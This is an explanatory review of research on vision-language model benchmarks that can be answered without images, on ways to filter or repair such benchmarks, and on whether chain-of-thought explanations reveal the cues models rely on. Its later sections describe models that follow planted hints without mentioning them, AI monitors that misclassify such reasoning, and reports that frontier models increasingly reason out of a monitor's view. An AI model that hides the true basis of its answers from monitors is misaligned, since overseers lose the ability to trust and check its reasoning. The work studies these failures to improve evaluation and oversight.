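MedGemma kept answering 37 of 128 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD correctly at every level of image noise and when the picture was black. The correct answer to 34 of those 37 was "No". MedGemma answered "No" to 81 of the 128 questions when the picture was black, so most of the 37 were correct only because they matched its default answer, not because the model was robust to noise.

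MedGemma's default answer depended on the order of the options. On a sample of 120 clean VQA-RAD images, it answered "No" to 65.8% of the questions in the original order and "Yes" to 77.5% when the order was reversed. When black pictures replaced photographs of the back of the eye, it chose "I don't know" for all 256, but never chose it after the researchers moved that option elsewhere in the list. A developer who tested only the original order would have wrongly concluded that the model recognises when an eye photograph is missing.

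### Doctors use the history too

A high text-only score may reflect medical skill, because good clinicians also infer a great deal from a patient's history. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did better when they had the history. Some of the text-only answers that Buckley and colleagues report show real knowledge. For example, one question mentioned a rash under ultraviolet light, and GPT-4V correctly named erythrasma, a skin infection that glows coral red under it.

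Models can reasonably answer a question without its image when the text describes the case in detail. Gu and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 86.6% on JAMA's questions with the images and 82.9% without them. Clinicians who assessed the benchmark judged it mostly answerable from text, so the mistake is using it to test vision. Incidental details about the patient seem to matter little. *MedQA-MM* removed or neutralised details such as occupation, travel and substance use in 302 questions where the answer didn't depend on them. Average accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +0.3 percentage points, depending on the model family.

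The defence is much weaker when the text contains no useful history. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing would score about 20%.

GPT-5's accuracy without the image depended on the incorrect answer options. When the researchers replaced all four with irrelevant ones from other questions, its text-only accuracy fell to 20%, the chance level for five options. Its accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out. GPT-5 may have been trained on the published questions, or it may have inferred the answers from how the exam writers chose the alternatives. Neither would help a doctor with a patient, because there would be no list of options to choose from.

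A doctor who hasn't received a scan would ask for it. GPT-4o came closest to doing this in the same test, declining to answer so often that it scored only 3.4%. It would rank last on accuracy alone, although it responded most sensibly to the missing images.

Using the patient's history is appropriate if a hospital wants a diagnosis based on the whole record. It is a problem if a radiologist wants an independent reading of the image, because the radiologist may then count the history twice. The history can also be wrong. Buckley and colleagues mention a patient with tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord, whose doctors repeatedly overlooked the signs on an MRI scan because they relied on a written interpretation. A model that similarly defers to text would probably repeat such a mistake.

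## Building image tests that text cannot answer

Benchmark makers have tried four ways to stop vision-language models from answering image questions from the text alone. They have deleted the questions that models can answer without the image, which takes the least work, rewritten those questions, kept the test private, and paired each question with two images that need different answers.

### Deleting the questions that text can answer

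Asadi and colleagues call their deletion method B-Clean. It starts with a benchmark and a group of models to compare:

1. Run every model on the whole benchmark without the images and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Delete every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and on the benchmark's training set, if there is one. Then delete any further questions this model answers correctly.
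4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

They applied it without step 3 to three models and three benchmarks. Each arrow runs from a model's accuracy on the full benchmark to its accuracy on the remaining questions. The model was given the images in both cases.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
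| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

MMMU-Pro removed questions that text-only models could answer, but three newer models still answered 45% to 50% of the remaining questions without images.

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but some of those questions may not have been flawed, because the method also deletes questions that a model answers correctly by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would delete about half of a benchmark that had no text cues. On MicroVQA, 240 questions remained, compared with about 219 if the three models' successes had been unrelated, so the models were mostly not succeeding on the same questions.

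On two of the three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places behind Gemini-3-Pro. The new gaps are about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, which could easily be chance. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more notable than the swap. On MicroVQA, the models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing even with the images, so the remaining questions are of little use for ranking them.

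Asadi and colleagues warn that the new scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning. A fourth model would have an advantage because nobody had deleted the questions it could answer from text.

### Why a filter fails on the next model

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how large that advantage can be on a text-only exam. Ovcharov started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the answer options, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov deleted the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the chance level of 25%. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, scored 51.5% from the options alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

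The filter had found real leaks, since 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of the deleted questions, but it missed leaks that only a stronger model could exploit. The options in this exam are complete legal statements, so a model that knows the law can often pick out the true one. A second legal benchmark, LEXam, showed no such leak because its options only refer back to the question, for example "i and iii".

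A model can also beat chance without reading the options, simply by favouring one position. Ovcharov corrects for this by calculating what the habit alone would earn:

habit score = sum over positions of (how often the model picks the position × how often the right answer is there)

Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered questions, but it picked A 92% of the time and A was right 29% of the time. Its habit score was 28.7%, so its answering habit accounts for nearly all of its accuracy.

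Filtering a test with one model can distort comparisons even among other models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests, but the ranking of the models depended on which one was used as the filter, and that model's score tended to fall the most. The remaining questions also included a disproportionate number on which human annotators had disagreed.

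A milder filter may do less damage. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) averaged the text-only accuracy of five models and deleted a question only if the average exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 9,465 of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Two more filters removed questions that were too easy or faulty, leaving 7,262. Scores on these put 27 models in almost the same order as scores on the full collection (rank correlation 0.98). But the models ranged from very small to very strong, which makes their overall order easy to preserve, so the correlation is weak evidence that filtering preserves the order of close rivals, such as the three models in the B-Clean experiment.

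### Patterns a model could learn

Running existing models without the image also misses patterns that a future model could learn from similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, look for these patterns directly. They split a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

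On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, this training raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7. A model could learn, for instance, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". On the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, training barely raised the text-only score, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of them without the image. GPT-4o was therefore probably relying on general knowledge, and rebalancing the answers would not prevent that.

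The researchers then deleted 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written rules that targeted predictable answers. For a model trained on similar questions, the score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while the score with the video fell only from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap therefore widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, which shows that it widened because of which questions were removed and not because the test was smaller.

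The deletion also changed what the benchmark measures. It removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown, Yang and colleagues therefore released the remaining questions as a separate test rather than a replacement for VSI-Bench.

### Editing one cue at a time

Good medical questions are scarce, so deleted ones are hard to replace. *MedQA-MM* also tried *matched repairs*, counterfactual edits that change one cue but keep the image, the medical target and the correct answer. GPT-5.4 proposed the edits, and 17 model configurations answered both versions of each question 20 times.

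| Cue | Edit | Pairs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | Lengthen one or two wrong options | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Wrong options use absolute words such as "never" or "only" | Soften or replace the claim | 101 | −3.50 points |
| Only the correct option specifies a location, direction or similar relation | Make the options more alike | 101 | −4.77 points |

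An edit might lower accuracy for some other reason, such as a longer wrong option sounding more plausible. To check this for length, the researchers shortened the correct option and left the wrong ones unchanged. Models that saw only the options then chose the correct one 6.8 points less often. The change was only 0.3 points in 21 cases where the text had stayed identical, which suggests that length itself matters.

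Option length has only a small effect on a whole benchmark, though. The correct option was the single longest one in 1,664 questions, about 22% of the total. If repairing all of them lowered accuracy on those questions by 6.58 points, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points. Text-only accuracy was about 32 points above chance, so option length can explain only a small part of that gap. Stronger models also seemed to depend less on option length. Accuracy on the repaired questions fell by 1.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 10.7 points for the small Qwen3.5-2B.

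The researchers also erased arrows, circles and similar marks from the images in 200 questions. Accuracy fell by 3.75 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 3.55 for GPT-5.4-mini, but by only 0.05 for GPT-5.4. Some of this loss may not reflect a shortcut, because an arrow shows where to look without naming the disease, and a model may fail to find the abnormality without it.

Removing incidental patient details from 302 questions barely changed average accuracy, but individual errors can be missed in an average. A GPT-5.4 judge found 372 responses that had used the patient's race, ethnicity or origin, and in 69 of these cases the model was right with the detail and wrong without it. That count includes answers that would have changed between runs anyway, and it excludes cases where the model was wrong with the detail and right without it. In a separate test where the researchers added details, GPT-5.4-mini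 correctly diagnosed a rare lung tumour but switched to sarcoidosis when the history also said that the patient identified as Black. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Some cues are hard to remove from an image. The audit found 65 cases in which text inside the image revealed or strongly suggested the answer, and the researchers could directly edit only 15 of them. Erasing an implant or a tube could change the image's medical content, so they excluded the nine confirmed cases of that kind.

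### Four grades of evidence

*MedQA-MM* grades the evidence about a cue as follows:

- *Screened candidate*: a rule or a model has flagged a possible cue, such as an unusually long correct option.
- *Ablation-supported candidate*: models can still answer the question in a partial-input test.
- *Repair-supported candidate*: removing the cue changes what models answer.
- *Expert-validated candidate*: medical experts judge that the repaired question is still valid and that the cue is weaker.

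A partial-input test shows that a question can be answered without the image, but only a repair can show which cue is responsible. Experts need to check the repairs because a drop in accuracy means little if the edit has broken the question, but their approval is not further evidence that models rely on the cue. Experts checked 150 of the 508 wording repairs. They judged 142 valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. They thought two of the 150 had failed to weaken the cue.

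### A text-only score below chance

The researchers combined filtering and repair to produce a set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, from 4,432 candidates in three collections.

| Input | Accuracy on the 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Question text and options | 5.21% |
| Options only | 12.33% |
| Image and options | 28.47% |
| Question text, options and image | 26.59% |

Random guessing would score about 20% or slightly more. Removing every text cue should lower a model's score only to that level, so something else must have lowered it to 5%.

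The most likely cause is the selection of questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 five-option questions and no text cues. A model guesses without the images and gets 200 right, and the test's makers delete those 200. If the model repeats its answers, it scores zero on the remaining 800, even though there were no cues to remove. A new model that guesses independently would still score about 20% on them.

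MedQA-MM rated candidate questions for difficulty and dependence on the image. If the ratings came from the same models as in the final test, or similar ones, this step would have removed many questions that those models happened to get right from the text. Refusals to answer could also lower the score, but in the wider audit only about 2% of responses were unreadable.

Selection might also explain why models did slightly worse when they received the question text as well as the image. A question is more likely to pass the screening if its text leads models to a wrong answer, and the same text can mislead them when the image is present. GPT-5.6, used as a judge, classified only 32 of 300 errors as cases where the text had overridden the image. Medical experts agreed with its classification in 92 of the 100 cases they reviewed.

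Faulty questions may be a bigger problem. In a separate review of 70 errors, experts attributed 29 to the question or its data, 21 to reasoning and 15 to misreading the image. Yuan and colleagues checked 695 questions that none of 12 models had answered correctly with the image and found that 27.8% were defective. A filter that keeps questions that models get wrong will also keep questions with wrong answer keys.

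The 5.21% figure therefore may not hold for a model released later. If a new model scores 45% on MedQA-MM with all the inputs, it may be better at reading images, or it may have found text cues that the older models missed, as GPT-5.6 did in the Ukrainian exam. Its developers need to run it without the images to find out. Comparing it with the older models would also be unfair if the test's makers had used those models to choose the questions.

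### Private tests and paired images

Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly renewed benchmarks, because public ones end up in training data. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe existing examples of this approach. Early image-recognition contests withheld the test labels and scored entries on a central server, and some newer tests use only material that appeared after a model's training data ended.

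Keeping a test private prevents memorisation but doesn't remove the shortcut cues. The text-only model that beat radiologists on ReXVQA was trained on similar public questions, not on the test itself. Ovcharov also found no evidence that memorisation explained the high scores on the judges' exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 could sometimes reproduce a wrong option that Ovcharov had withheld, which suggests those questions were in their training data, but they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone. Outsiders also can't check a private test for cues.

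Paired images deal with text cues more directly. VQA v2, a 2017 benchmark, pairs a question with two images that call for different answers. Because the text is the same, a model that ignores the image will give the same answer both times and get at most one right.

When a question is paired with two images that have different answers, a model that ignores the images can still reach 50% if each image counts separately. If it must get both right to earn a point, it scores zero, or 4% if it guesses afresh each time among five options. In the image swaps by Gu and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the replacements, so it could have got both versions right in anywhere from 35% to 51.7% of cases. The share with both right would better measure whether it follows the image.

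Suitable pairs are hard to make in medicine, because a detailed case history may fit only one diagnosis. The two images may also come from different hospitals or scanners, so a model could tell them apart without detecting the disease. A text-only test would not reveal this problem. The pairs would need to be matched on such variables, as in the hip fracture study.

Matched pairs scored together are the best of these designs for testing whether a model reads images. Repairs are more useful for testing whether one particular cue matters. Filtering is a reasonable way to compare a fixed group of models quickly, as long as nobody assumes the filtered set will stay free of shortcuts.

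### What a benchmark report should include

*MedQA-MM* recommends publishing accuracy for all four combinations of inputs in the table above, together with the source of each question, any suspected cues, and the status of repairs and expert checks. The other studies support several additions:

- the chance level, and a correction for models that favour one answer position
- the models, prompts and thresholds used for filtering, and how many questions each step removed
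- a new text-only run for every model in the ranking, including models released after the filtering
- a comparison with deleting the same number of questions at random
- the share of the remaining questions that experts consider faulty

Test results should list the text-only score and the gain from the image separately, as *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) does for questions about traffic videos. On one collection, MM-AU, the video improved every model's accuracy only after the researchers filtered the questions. A single overall score would not have shown this.

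Benchmark papers differ in how fully they report their screening. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) names the model families it ran without images and gives its threshold, an average text-only score of two thirds. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, also removed questions answerable from text, as well as questions that were too easy for models. But it does not report which models it used to screen out the easy questions, what threshold it applied or how many questions it removed. It acknowledges that the effect on its rankings is therefore unknown.

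## Whether a model's explanation reveals the cue

A benchmark score can't show how a model reached a particular answer. Many vision-language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a doctor or engineer might read this to look for a shortcut. Convincing visual detail in the reasoning doesn't prove that the model used the image, since models also describe images they never received. Researchers therefore plant a cue themselves, so they know what the explanation should mention.

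### The planted-cue test

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, used a typical version of the test on text models:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to one of the options. One cue was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured that option. Another was a block of metadata above the question, with a field that gave the answer.
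3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to the option in the cue.
4. Have another model read each explanation and judge whether it acknowledges using the cue.

If the explanation leaves out the cue, the test counts it as *unfaithful*, meaning it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues required the explanation to give the cue as a reason, while some other studies count any mention of it, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

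Some answers would have landed on the cued option anyway. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, allowed for this by asking each question ten times with the cue and ten times without it:

effect of the cue = P(cued answer | cue) − P(cued answer | no cue)

If a model chooses B in one of ten attempts without the cue and in eight of ten with it, the cue's effect is 0.7. The model would probably have given about one of those eight B answers without the cue.

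### Cues in the text and cues in the image

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran planted-cue tests on text models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the tests showed that models acknowledge a direct suggestion, such as one from a professor, more often than a less obvious cue in the metadata.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that when three small text models changed their answers to match a cue, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention the cue. Nearly all of them omitted it when the cue was metadata or black squares marking an option.

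Their AI judge's labels on individual explanations were unreliable, though. Only 36% of the explanations it flagged as naming the cue did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. For every 100 explanations that named the cue, the judge would correctly flag 31 and wrongly flag about 55 others, for a total of about 86. Because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, the overall rate may still be roughly right.

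Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the test to images. They took 100 questions about which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera. Each question had one version in which the cue favoured the right answer and one in which it favoured the wrong answer. The text cues had rough counterparts in the image:

| Cue in the text | Cue in the image |
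|---|---|
| A hint beside the question | A hint written on the picture |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, named the cues much more often than other models, which almost never did. The reasoning models still named image cues less often than text cues and hardly ever mentioned the position of the objects or the thickness of a box. OpenAI releases only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, which may omit some mentions of the cues.

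The researchers suspect that models name a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. They also tested two standard photo datasets with built-in shortcuts. All the models sometimes cited the background as a reason for classifying a bird as a waterbird or a landbird. None cited a celebrity's gender as a reason for deciding whether their hair was blond, though many mentioned the gender. If the researchers are right, the shortcuts developers most need to know about are the least likely to appear in a model's reasoning.

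An explanation can still be a warning sign even if it doesn't mention the cue. Some explanations reasoned correctly towards the right answer and then abruptly switched to the cued one. This happened more often when the cue was misleading, so it is worth checking whether the reasoning contradicts the answer. It happened less often with image cues, so they are harder to catch this way too.

The difference between text and image may depend more on the kind of cue than on its location. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put the same written hints either in the prompt or in the picture, and for most hints, the influence on the answer was similar in both places and about as easy to detect. Their mathematics problems were also written inside the picture, so the models had to read text there anyway. A thicker box differs from these hints because it contains no words for an explanation to repeat.

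Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also varied what they told AI monitors that read the models' explanations. A monitor told that a hint might be present could often detect its influence on reasoning-trained models, because their explanations tended to mention it. A monitor asked only whether the answer came from the text or the image did worse, often misclassifying long, fluent reasoning built around the hint as reasoning based on the image. Like the second monitor, a hospital usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for.

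In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. These include mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

### Naming a cue and following it anyway

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is less likely to fall for a misleading cue when its explanation names that cue. In the main experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about the colours of polygons, such as which colour the eight-sided one was. It got 50 of 100 scenes right without any cues, and the comparison uses 50 scenes that it had solved.

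The researchers first marked the image to point to a wrong answer. They then added a written hint that pointed to the same answer. The polygon and its colour did not change.

| Response | Marks on the image | Marks and written hint |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue, named at least one cue | 4 | 43 |
| Followed the cue, named none | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted the cue, named at least one cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted the cue, named none | 3 | 1 |

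Adding the hint raised cue-following errors from 44 of 50 scenes (88%) to 49 (98%), while *silent failures*, meaning errors where the explanation named no cue, fell from 40 (80%) to 6 (12%). A developer who tracked only silent failures would have reported a large improvement even though the model made more errors.

The two rates can move in opposite directions because

silent failures = cue-following errors × share of those errors that name no cue

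The product is 0.88 × 0.91 = 0.80 with the marks alone and 0.98 × 0.12 = 0.12 with both the marks and the hint. It fell only because the second factor fell. The written hint gave the model something easy to mention, and the model then followed the hint.

Most of the new disclosure concerned only the hint. Of the 49 explanations for errors made with both cues present, 35 mentioned only the hint, three only the marks, five both and six neither. The marks were therefore missing from 41 of the 49, hardly better than the 40 of 44 when they were the only cue. The model may not have recognised the marks as a separate cue, or the hint may have been enough to change the answer, so these omissions don't prove that it concealed the marks' influence.

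Warning the model didn't reduce errors either. When the text attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator and said it might be wrong, silent failures fell to 5 of 49 scenes, from 39 with the image marks alone, but total errors stayed at 43. The researchers also asked models to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues before answering. On 40 polygon scenes, this removed the last six silent failures but left the errors at 39. On 65 recoloured photographs, errors rose from 83% to 95%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the request increased errors in seven, reduced them in three and made no difference in two.

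Adding a text hint does not reliably reduce silent errors. On the polygon scenes, three of the four open models made more errors overall but fewer silent ones with the hint, while Gemma3 made more of both. On the photographs, total and silent errors both rose in all four models. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's cue-following errors rose from 19 to 57 of 68 scenes, and at least 49 of the 57 were silent.

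Some newer closed models also followed the cues. GPT-6 Luna did so in 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, but it followed them in none of the 48 cases with photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and named a cue every time. These groups are too small, and the procedures too varied, to rank the companies.

The main result has several other limits. It comes from one model and 50 scenes, and the researchers focused on this comparison after the fact. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in errors runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, but it includes zero once the researchers correct for all their comparisons. The fall in silent failures, of 56 to 80 points, is much more certain. All four open models are small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. An AI judge decided whether each explanation named a cue, but in a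 check it agreed with the final human labels in 54 of 55 judgments about image cues and all 58 about text cues.

Adding the hint also made the misleading evidence stronger, so the experiment can't show that acknowledging a cue causes a model to follow it. It does show that a model can disclose more without resisting more. Disclosure still has some value, because a reader who learns that an answer rests on a hint can discount the answer.

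### Faithful but incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava object to the planted-cue test because an explanation that omits the cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of parallel operations, and a short text has to leave most of it out. They support their objection with three kinds of experiment on text models.

First, the researchers ran other faithfulness tests on explanations that had failed the planted-cue test. One test replaces the whole explanation with three dots. If the answer changes, the explanation contributed to it. By this measure, in many settings more than 20% of the failed explanations were faithful, and in one setting up to 60% were. Another test makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checks whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the failed explanations they could test this way passed.

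They then let the models try again. For each question they sampled 128 responses and kept the *n* that followed the cue, of which *c* named it. The chance that a random selection of *k* of these includes at least one that names the cue is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's suggestion, this reached almost 0.9 for the model Gemma 3 at k = 16, and stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the metadata and the black squares it barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava read the steep rise as a sign of incompleteness, since the model can name the professor if it has enough chances.

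Finding a mention of the cue somewhere in 16 responses is weak evidence that a model's explanation reveals it, because a doctor normally reads only one explanation. If each response had a 13% chance of naming the cue, 16 responses would include at least one mention 89% of the time. The researchers respond that, if mentions were random, the chance of seeing one would grow similarly for every cue as responses were added. But that growth depends on the starting rate. At 0.5% per response, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is only 8%.

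Their strongest evidence comes from swapping explanations between questions with and without the cue. They compared two effects on the probability of the cued answer:

- *direct effect*: add the cue to the question, but keep the explanation that the model wrote without it
- *indirect effect*: leave the cue out of the question, but supply the explanation that the model wrote with it

Suppose the cued answer has a 10% probability at first and 40% after the second swap. The indirect effect is then 30 percentage points, and the explanation must carry some of the cue's influence even if it never names the cue. With the professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and sometimes exceeded the direct effect. So these explanations helped determine the models' answers, rather than only justifying answers the models had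 already settled on.

An explanation can influence a model's answer without mentioning the cue behind it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found this in some models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, where explanations that omitted the cue steadily raised confidence in the cued answer. They found the reverse in other reasoning models, where confidence was high from the start and hardly changed, even when the explanation acknowledged the cue.

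The dispute is partly about what "faithful" should mean. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an explanation may have played a part in the decision even if it doesn't mention the cue. They also accept the planted-cue test as a measure of what a model reports, which is more useful to someone looking for a shortcut than knowing whether the explanation affected the answer. If a model's explanation supports a wrong diagnosis with details that aren't in the scan, the explanation may well affect the answer, but the reader still won't learn from it that a hint in the metadata prompted it.

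### Changing the reasoning itself

Supplying a different explanation can also change the model's answer simply because the explanation contains an answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues checked for this using 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues in both image and text. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B different texts to continue from and recorded which option it then preferred.

| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
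|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Its own explanation, written with the cues present | 3 |
| Its own explanation, written without the cues | 30 |
| Only the answer from that clean explanation | 38 |
| The clean explanation with the answer removed | 1 |

The answer alone worked better than the full explanation, and the explanation without the answer was nearly useless. The edited explanations contained mostly general strategy, so a more informative description of the image might have done better. Still, some of the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured and attributed to the reasoning could come from explanations simply stating the cued answer.

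Some newer models zoom in on part of an image, add the enlarged crop to their chain of thought, and continue writing. This looks like good evidence that the model is consulting the image. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this by either replacing the crops with crops of the wrong region or having GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. The changes in accuracy below are in percentage points and come from two tests that require finding small details in large pictures.

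| Model | Test | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |

All four losses from mistakes in the text were statistically significant, but none of the losses from wrong crops was. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore their own crops. They blame training that rewarded the models for including a crop whether or not it showed anything useful. When GPT-4o received only the crops from DeepEyes on V* Bench, it could answer just 59% of the questions.

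The comparison probably understates the role of the crops, because the researchers kept the text fixed when they replaced the crops. If the model had zoomed in on a sign and written "the sign is red", that sentence remained after the crop changed. The model also still had the original image. Replacing a crop could therefore have a small effect even if the crop was useful when the model first requested it. Still, the experiment shows that a crop appearing in the reasoning is poor evidence that the final answer depends on it.

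Liu and colleagues then trained a model with a reward for crops that were small but sufficient for another model to answer the question. GPT-4o could now answer 76% of the V* Bench questions from the crops alone. Wrong crops lowered accuracy by 3.66 points, a statistically significant drop, while mistakes in the text still lowered it by 17.80 points. On HR-Bench 4K, wrong crops lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.63 points, which could have been chance.

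Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, changed the image instead of the reasoning. An image editor removed one object, such as a backpack, and the researchers measured how much the probabilities of the answers shifted:

shift = ½ × sum over answers of |probability before − probability after|

If removing an object from the picture changes the probabilities of three answers from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%, the shift is 0.3. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift, so listing everything in the picture earns no credit.

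Across eight open models and two datasets, the size of the shift correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned the object. The correlation averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other when models reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered first and explained afterwards. The higher correlation for later explanations is surprising because they can't have helped produce the answer, but a model can focus them on whatever supports the answer it has already chosen.

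Noise may also explain part of the gap. The researchers passed 500 images through the editor without removing anything and tested one model on them. The average shift was 0.035 when the model answered first and 0.079 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.096 and 0.138 when an object was removed. More than half of the shift in the reasoning-first case could therefore have come from the editing process or from differences in the generated reasoning. This would weaken any correlation between the shift and what the explanation mentions, even if the model described its evidence accurately.

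## Measuring which input decided a prediction

A model's written explanation does not reliably show which inputs it used. A tester can also change a trained model's inputs and record the effect on the output. Methods differ in what they substitute for the original input and in whether they record accuracy or the model's score for an answer, and both choices can change the conclusion.

### Removing an input

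The simplest measure is the accuracy a model loses when one input is missing:

importance of the image = accuracy(image and text) − accuracy(text only)

This is the partial-input test again, used to judge a model instead of a benchmark. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) describes two ways it can fail. If a model misreads an image and answers wrongly, it will probably also answer wrongly without the image. The difference in accuracy is then zero, although the image determined the answer. The test also fails when the task is to decide whether a caption matches an image. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for an image of a dog will also reject it without the image, so the image again appears not to matter.

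The result may also reflect the task more than the model. LXMERT, an image-and-text model from 2019, answered 31% of a set of visual questions correctly without the image and 8% without the question. The answer to a question that begins "How many" is a number, but an image without a question could go with almost any answer.

Many models can't run with an input missing, so the tester has to substitute something for it. A blank picture or a row of zeros is unlike anything in most training data, so the model may react to the unfamiliar substitute as well as to the missing evidence. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced a missing image with black or white pictures, zeros, whitespace characters and random values. These substitutes mostly did no better than leaving the image out, and in some settings they made both accuracy and calibration worse.

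A model's score without an input also depends on its default answer. In one test in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA scored 94% on 300 questions with the images, 88% or 78% when parts of the images were black, and 50% with no image. Without an image it got every negative case right and every positive case wrong, so it was giving the same answer each time. The 50% therefore reflects the balance of the test set. If 80% of the cases had been negative, the same behaviour would have scored 80%, and the image would have seemed much less important.

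Replacing an input with zeros sometimes works fine. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) compares a model's output with and without visual input to reduce invented details. It got similar results when it replaced the visual input with zeros and with a substitute trained to represent "no image". But a tester can't know in advance whether zeros will work, so it is worth trying at least two replacements.

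### Shuffling an input between examples

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, avoid blank inputs by borrowing a real one. They keep the question, for example, but take the image from another randomly chosen test example. The score is the accuracy lost, usually divided by the original accuracy so that a more accurate model doesn't get a higher score for that reason alone:

Perceptual Score = (accuracy − accuracy after shuffling) / accuracy

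LXMERT's accuracy on VQA v2 was 69.0%. It fell to 36.5% with shuffled images and 27.4% with shuffled questions. These relative drops give scores of 47% for the image and 60% for the question, which don't have to add up to 100%.

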